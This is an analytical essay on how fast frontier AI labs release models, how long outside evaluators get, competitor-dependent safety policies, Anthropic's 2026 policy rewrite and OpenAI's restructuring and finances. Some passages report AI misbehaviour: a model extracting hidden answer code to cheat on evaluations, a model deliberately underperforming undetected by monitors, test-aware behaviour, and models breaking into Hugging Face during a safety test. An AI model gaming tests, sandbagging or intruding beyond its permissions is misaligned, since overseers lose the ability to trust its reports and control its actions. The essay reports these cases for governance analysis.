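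The evaluators mostly blame their own weak position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, similarly told Axios that labs give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This explains why labs can offer so little time, but not why they want to. One possible reason is secrecy, since each extra week of testing is another week in which outsiders have access to an unreleased model. Another is a planned launch date, which competition from a rival can make hard to move.

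Evaluators have an interest in asking for longer tests, which would give them more work and influence. They also have reasons to hold back some complaints. METR discloses that its access to unreleased models and free computing power encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies." When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR (2026) says OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

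### The labs' reply

OpenAI responded to the Financial Times by saying that automated tests had made its testing process more efficient. According to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of that model's general release, the company has since used about 700,000 hours of chip time on automated red teaming, in which software searches for ways around a model's safeguards. On 10,000 chips, this would take 70 hours, or about three days. A person typing prompts could do only a tiny fraction of it in six months, so calendar time is a poor measure of how many attacks a lab has tried.

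Automation helps most when the tests already exist and a computer can score them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what happens otherwise. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

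| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | (beyond the range METR considers reliable) |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. Another week with the same tasks probably wouldn't have helped much. METR needed harder tasks, which take much longer to build.

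Harder tests can also be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be useful. So models are getting through the existing tests faster, as the labs say, partly because those tests have become too easy.

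A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without them noticing. More testing time alone doesn't solve this problem, which weakens the case for judging safety by the length of a test. In discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR argues that if later models misbehave less, an ordinary pre-release test can't show whether they have improved or learned to hide their misbehavior. Telling the difference would take deep access to the lab's internal systems.

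The labs can also say that they now run their own evaluations throughout development, as well as before and after release (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited set of trusted organizations on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July. OpenAI says it used the preview to strengthen the safeguards, but the US government had also restricted the model's release, so the extra 13 days may not have been OpenAI's choice.

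Testing after a limited release can find weaknesses in a model's safeguards. SecureBio tested how GPT-5.6 Sol handled high-risk biology questions after the model's limited release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model refused 66% of them, while the best performers refuse more than 90%. This result supports testing in stages, but it came after some customers already had the model.

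A third defense is that each release now changes less. Segreto (2026) found in *The Release Clock* that the average gap between OpenAI's flagship releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29. He attributes part of this to labs shipping small upgrades instead of saving everything for one big model. With more frequent releases, shorter tests can add up to more testing overall. If OpenAI tested every model for a week, it would do about three and a half weeks of testing a year at the 2024 pace and ten weeks at the 2026 pace.

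GPT-6 Astra didn't fit the pattern of longer tests for bigger changes. OpenAI calls it a significant step up in cyber capabilities and the first of its models to reach the highest danger level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, yet SecureBio had less time to test it than GPT-5.5. SecureBio was testing biology, so the cybersecurity tests may have been longer. The pace of releases also makes the evaluators' standard of twenty business days hard to meet. That is 28 calendar days, nearly the whole interval between Anthropic's releases, though a lab can test one model while it trains the next.

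### Risks before the release date

All these figures measure time before a public launch, which may be the wrong endpoint. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that a lab's internal use of a model could be dangerous, and that even storing the model creates a risk of theft. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or testing.

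AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that longer tests before release could backfire. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. During such a delay, a lab can use the model to build a stronger one while outsiders have little idea of what it can do. The post therefore recommends delaying public release only if the lab also slows its internal use and development. Its author is far from confident and accepts that an early release may raise the short-term risk of misuse.

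A lab with a rival has a strong reason to start using new models internally early. While OpenAI was still testing GPT-5.6 internally, its researchers' average daily use was already more than twice the highest level for GPT-5.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had made the model widely available to its own staff, whereas xAI said it had completed its outside tests before wide internal release.

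Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has required Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law that would require every lab to use a new model only for safety testing for at least 10 days, a minimum that might later rise to 90. A fixed period would at least stop labs from competing by shortening this stage.

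### Whether releases follow rivals' releases

If labs hurry because of one another, their launches might bunch together. No systematic study seems to have tested this for frontier labs, but there are plenty of anecdotes. S&P Global (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 set off a series of announcements, first Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that labs now release models in "synchronized bursts", and lists several Chinese and American models from around the Lunar New Year. But several labs can launch around a holiday without reacting to one another. The paper also describes the American models as following the Chinese ones, although Claude Opus 4.6 came out 11 days before the first Chinese release for which it gives a date.

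Some releases will fall close together by chance. Segreto counted 23 flagship models from seven labs in the first half of 2026, an average of one every eight days. If launches happened at random at that rate, another would follow within a week about 58% of the time, and the median gap would be five and a half days. Clustering would make the median shorter still, but Segreto's was seven days. The data show no sign of clustering, though the sample is too small to rule it out and mixes rivals' launches with successive launches by the same lab.

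The closest formal study covers much smaller projects. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) applied Hill and Stein's framework from structural biology to 66,935 models that developers had built from popular open models and shared on Hugging Face. They compared the number of "likes" each model received with how long after the original it was released and how many competing versions came out the same week. A model released 100 days later received roughly 10% fewer likes, and doubling the number of competitors was associated with about 5% fewer.

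This suggests that early release is rewarded, but part of the effect may be an artifact. Liu and colleagues counted likes on a single day in February 2026, so later models had had less time to collect them. They adjusted for downloads, which also build up over time, but not directly for each model's age. They acknowledge that likes don't measure technical quality or safety. Unlike Hill and Stein, they can therefore show only that later models were less popular, not that hurried work was worse.

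A researcher could build a better test from existing records. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* uses a dataset of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, assembled to study why some models reached Europe late. The researcher could shift each lab's release dates at random, keeping the usual gaps between them, and check whether the real dates fall closer to rivals' releases than the shifted dates do. Even a clear result would show only that labs time their announcements, because a lab can hold back a finished model for weeks and launch it the day after a competitor.

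Release dates alone don't show whether Anthropic rushed Claude Opus 4.5. It came out on 24 November 2025, six days after Gemini 3, which suggests a hurried response. But the UK AI Security Institute had started testing it on 13 November, before Google's launch, and had slightly longer with it than with Anthropic's previous model in the table. Anthropic may have expected Gemini 3 and planned around it, or it may have kept to a date it had set months earlier. Anthropic hasn't published its original schedule, which would settle the question.

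## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Labs keep their release schedules private, but many publish frontier safety policies with rules for when they must delay a model's release. These policies usually have three parts. The lab names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It lists the safeguards a model past that threshold needs, and it explains what it will do if the model is ready before the safeguards are.

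Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer make a good case that the model posed little risk of helping novices with chemical or biological weapons, so it applied protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic's policy at the time called for holding the model back if the protections weren't ready.

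OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. The halting conditions matter most for speed because they are the only part of a policy that delays a company when its safety work is incomplete.

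### How competitors entered the texts

METR proposed these policies in 2023 and worked on them with Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's fear, from the start, that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. METR suggested an escape clause that would let a lab keep going if others posed an unacceptable danger and the lab had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

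The clauses that labs adopted later mostly required less. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of thirteen published policies took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The brief is about marginal risk, meaning the risk a lab adds when its competitors' models already exist.

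| Lab | Date of the wording | How a competitor's model can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It removed this line in September 2025 but may still accept weaker security if equally capable public models have it. |
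| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model". |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer's High or Critical system lacks comparable ones. |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before relaxing its requirements for a capability, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has such a system without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

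Meta's wording gives a competitor's release more influence than OpenAI's does, and outsiders are less likely to notice that influence. A competitor's release can lead OpenAI to make an exception, which it has to announce. Under Meta's wording, the release can keep a new model from reaching the threshold at all, because an attack that a rival's model already makes possible would occur without Meta's, so Meta would have no exception to announce. Williams and colleagues point out that it's unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

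Google DeepMind wrote that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". This is most plausible for safeguards against theft, since a thief who can't steal one lab's model may steal an equally capable one from another lab.

No lab gives commercial cost as a reason for its clause, but Williams and colleagues suspect that cost plays a part, because safeguards take time and money. All the wording in the table dates from a period of about six months, but this is weak evidence of growing pressure, because Meta was publishing its first policy.

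To use such a clause safely, a lab has to know what the competitor's model can do, how well that model's safeguards work, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would raise the total risk. All of this is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic wasn't even sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A lab under competitive pressure may also be too quick to conclude that a competitor's safeguards are weak.

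How much a second unsafe model adds to total risk depends on the type of danger. A terrorist gains nothing from the second model only if he knows about the first, can easily switch to it and gets no benefit from combining the two. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people who use an unsafe model. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

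### How small steps add up

Total risk can keep rising even if every lab correctly judges how much risk it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack using AI is 1% and depends on the most dangerous model that anyone has released. Labs A and B each have a policy that lets them release a model if it adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the existing risk.

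Lab B has a model that would raise the risk from 1% to 1.8%, so it holds the model back. Then Lab A releases a model that raises the risk to 1.4%. Lab B's unchanged model would now add only 0.4 percentage points, so Lab B releases it. Lab A then measures its next model against 1.8%, and so on.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added risk as the lab counts it | Added risk since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
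| 1 (Lab A) | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2 (Lab B) | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 3 (Lab A) | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 (Lab B) | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

After ten releases the risk is five times as high, although neither lab has broken its rule. Each lab can also truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, since the risk would fall only to 4.6% if Lab B withdrew the tenth model. If releases came as often as OpenAI and Anthropic's flagship models did in the first half of 2026, ten would take about five months.

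Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one developer drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer partly guards against such a race. If every lab had the same clause, none could use it to relax first, because each would need a less protective competitor to point to. But a single lab without such a rule could still lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

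A fixed baseline would stop the ratchet. If both labs in the example measured added risk from the original 1%, the second release would break the 0.5-point limit. Some labs use fixed baselines to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. But a competitor's release can still affect the safeguards that these labs require once a model crosses the threshold. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools, so its baseline can move with each release.

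The example shows how risk could build up, but Williams and colleagues don't report any case of a lab lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The first version, from 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version broadened the exception to cases where another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. From then on, the promise depended on what competitors did, but the condition was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as firm.

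Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security that could protect model weights from state-backed hackers, and doesn't promise to do so alone.

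Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters most when a lab can't tell what its competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often.

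The new policy includes commitments for three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safety measures are at least as good overall |
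| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In version 3.0, "highly capable" mainly meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That situation worries most people who write about race dynamics, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in it. Its promise to delay when it leads may rarely apply, since recent leads have been short.

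The commitment to match careful competitors resembles the assurances that could sustain a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a lead fits that model less well, because the promise ends when a rival gets close, while the leader in the model has to let its rival catch up.

Anthropic has replaced its old pause commitment with a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report published every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other labs, it must describe how its competitors compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that comparison is a major part of the justification, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to choose directors.

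Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In version 3.4, from July 2026, it wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the commitments don't cover. This wording doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, but the company did later delay training a powerful model over security concerns. The revisions have both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews. In July Anthropic stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance would see the full Risk Reports, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

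### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Government priorities had moved toward competitiveness and economic growth, and federal discussions of AI safety had made little progress. And a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

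The problem with the tests is partly a result of rapid development. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether AI helps people do dangerous biological work, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic also said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. The lack of clear, current evidence then becomes a reason not to commit to a pause.

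Karnofsky is more direct about what the old policy would have required. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protection by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought either would be a bad idea.

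The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to find that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger burdensome obligations. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

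The timing looks bad, but Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for a new policy for about a year. Both are evidence against the simplest suspicion about the timing.

Anthropic doesn't list revenue or investors among its reasons for the change, but it acknowledges in the policy that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Karnofsky writes that he wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He argues that very burdensome rules with small benefits lead staff to follow the letter of the rules instead of the spirit, and turn people against safety work generally. The burden on the business therefore affected what Anthropic was willing to promise, though this doesn't show that it was the main reason for the change.

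### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

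The argument holds only if the lab that pauses is more careful than the labs that overtake it. That may be true of Anthropic, but any lab can believe it about itself, and they can't all be right. The argument also depends on how the other labs respond. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back, this can make its rivals either slow down somewhat or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

A pause might also persuade governments to act. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Karnofsky expects a pause to have the opposite effect while the evidence is unclear, because people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing unilaterally to warn others could someday be the best option, but he doesn't want to commit to it in advance.

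The argument is strongest against a pause of several years, which could well leave a lab unable to influence the most advanced systems. It's much weaker against a few extra weeks of testing, which might lose a lab some sales but would hardly affect a strong research team's ability to do safety research.

### Whether Anthropic gave in to commercial pressure

Critics complain that Anthropic abandoned its promise before it became hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarized the change as Anthropic no longer committing to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else had already released one. The same post includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

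In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. A third commenter complained that few people had mentioned the financial interests of Anthropic's leaders, who could become very rich when the company listed its shares. Those interests are a reason to examine the leaders' arguments carefully, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

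Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favorably. They say Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used its escape clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They note that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing safeguard, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

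But a promise can be useful even if people doubt that the lab would keep it in full. Karnofsky says researchers developed Anthropic's classifiers largely because of pressure from the old policy, and that the company wouldn't otherwise have made its models as hard to misuse. That urgency disappeared when staff turned to the next level, where the goals seemed out of reach. So the defenders have a good case for dropping requirements that Anthropic could meet only by stopping for years, but a weaker one for dropping difficult requirements that it could have met with a shorter delay.

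Anthropic kept safeguards that it had already put in place at what it called reasonable cost, and made the expensive future ones depend on what its competitors do. A company protecting its revenue would do this, but so might a nonprofit that thought it had to stay at the frontier to be useful. Rivalry between labs clearly influenced the decision, because Anthropic says so, but in its explanation it doesn't connect the decision to a funding round, a payment date or a revenue target.

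Competition is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic left out less demanding promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have depended on competitors or on security methods that don't exist yet. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its commercial options open, or it may have shared Karnofsky's general distrust of binding promises in a field that changes quickly.

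## OpenAI's need for capital

Anthropic gave no financial reason for dropping its promise to pause. The influence of money is easier to trace at OpenAI, because the company has changed its legal form twice and both times said it needed more capital. If the growth critics are right, these changes should have weakened the protections that disadvantaged investors.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By March 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, staff and supercomputers, so it set up a company that could raise money from investors.

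### How the profit cap worked

The nonprofit controlled the new company, OpenAI LP. The nonprofit's *Form 990*, its tax filing for 2019, says the aim was to "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent" while keeping checks and balances. Investors could earn up to an agreed multiple of their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019).

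An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The cap was partly a way of sharing wealth, but OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also presents it as a safety measure, because without a limit on returns the company might have an incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose a careful launch would certainly bring the same investor $1 billion, while a rushed one has an even chance of bringing $5 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the rushed launch is worth $2.5 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about money prefers it. With returns capped at $1 billion, it is worth $500 million on average, so the investor prefers the careful launch.

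If all these sums were a tenth as large, the cap would never apply and the investor would again want to rush. A 100x cap could make investors cautious only after OpenAI had become enormously successful.

A lower cap limits investors' returns sooner but makes the investment less attractive. An investor who thinks OpenAI has a one in five chance of success, and expects nothing if it fails, only breaks even on average with a cap of five times the investment. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. Investors probably became less willing to accept such terms as OpenAI sought larger sums.

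The 2019 structure had other protections. Investors signed documents accepting that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said at the time that it was focusing on research, not commercial products. By November 2026, ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers and carried advertising.

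### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI makes a more unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. In 2019 it added that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if its own investors received nothing.

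OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to AGI for the promise to apply. The promise also applies only if the rival gets close before OpenAI does, so two labs that are nearly level could both keep competing. The same Charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which gives it a reason to race.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, doesn't repeat the promise. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and a 2025 agreement with California requires the company to publish it, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. *Our principles* does say that OpenAI may have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before proceeding, which is a much weaker commitment than giving up the race.

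The new principles came out a month after OpenAI's largest funding round. The timing fits the growth critics' prediction, but OpenAI may instead have disliked a promise that nobody knew how to apply. Either way, money has made the promise harder to keep. If OpenAI stopped competing, its investors could lose most of their investment, and OpenAI would still owe money for the computing power it had ordered.

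### What investors and state officials demanded

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. According to press reports at the time, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert to a for-profit structure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline in March 2025. It agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

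In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares.

Few cases show pressure this clearly, because this one involved a sum of money, a date and a required decision. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and ordinary shares replaced those with capped returns. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26%. Under the old rules it would have received all profits above the caps, so it gave up most of what it stood to gain if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful.

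OpenAI's original plan went further and would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, who supervise charities as state attorneys general, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Bonta later told Fortune (2025) that his office would not go to court to oppose the recapitalization.

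The terms are in Delaware's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them | The nonprofit's board may choose to give up the special shares that carry this power |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Directors may disagree about which decisions concern safety |
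| Releases | A committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee depends on the company for information |
| Independence | The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, and within a year one more nonprofit director must also stay off it | Other directors can sit on both boards |
| Major changes | California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission | The notice gives the state time to act, but the memorandum contains no veto |

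Investors accepted these terms. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December 2025, and investors committed another $122 billion in March 2026. OpenAI therefore didn't have to end the nonprofit's oversight to raise the money, although it had first proposed doing so. Investors' demand for ordinary shares led to the removal of the cap on their returns, but officials with no money at stake helped preserve the power to halt a release.

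*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) documents another apparent loosening. In its 2024 tax filing, the nonprofit shortened its mission statement and removed the mention of safety. But this change has less legal weight than it seems to, because the agreement with California relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

### Who can stop a release

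The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow it. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings and must receive all the information its directors receive, including anything further about safety. The committee has had most of this authority since a decision in September 2024, so the states were protecting an existing power.

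The agreements are clearest about releases. They also let the committee review how OpenAI develops models and require measures to reduce risk, but they don't expressly cover halting a training run or stopping staff from using a model before release.

Not For Private Gain had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charity's purpose. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

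The nonprofit's board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pushed for his return, and he was back within five days. So a board can have every legal power it needs and still lose if employees and investors oppose it. This makes Kolter's position more fragile than the agreements suggest, especially since everyone else on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board when the restructuring closed.

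Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who says this publicly may be more willing to stop a release, but can't do so alone.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now runs a competitor, xAI. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he gave OpenAI $38 million and later sued, accusing Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. A three-week trial in Oakland, California, ended on 18 May 2026, when an advisory jury found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

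Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as Fortune (2026) points out. Musk also accused Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in the for-profit arm in 2023, of helping OpenAI betray that purpose. According to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026), that claim failed because it depended on his claim against OpenAI.

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's lawyers argued in Musk's lawsuit that he had known about plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017, had pushed for one himself, and had even registered a company for the purpose through his family office. If so, people on both sides of the dispute had already decided in 2017 that a pure nonprofit wouldn't be enough, when OpenAI had no shareholders who could demand growth. The need for capital came from what the founders wanted to build, and investors' demands followed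 once OpenAI had taken their money.

### Revenue, losses and the computing bill

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion at the start of 2026 and almost $50 billion in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Earlier reports had put the September figure near $70 billion. Reuters' source said the higher figure came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud providers that OpenAI leaves out. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* says investors had added 70% growth to a $40 billion starting figure. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other companies that sell to the AI industry fell after the correction.

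OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss fell from 150% to 109% of revenue, but OpenAI still spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. In the same quarter, Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. OpenAI has cut prices to win business customers from Anthropic, so their rivalry is adding to OpenAI's need for outside money.

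| Date | Money raised or sought | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $122 billion, including commitments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank | $852 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | About $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion |
| November 2026 | $11 billion received, in a round of $15 billion to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

These figures come from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) and from *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The November money would cover about one quarter's operating loss. The March round would cover eleven quarters if all of it arrived and losses stayed the same.

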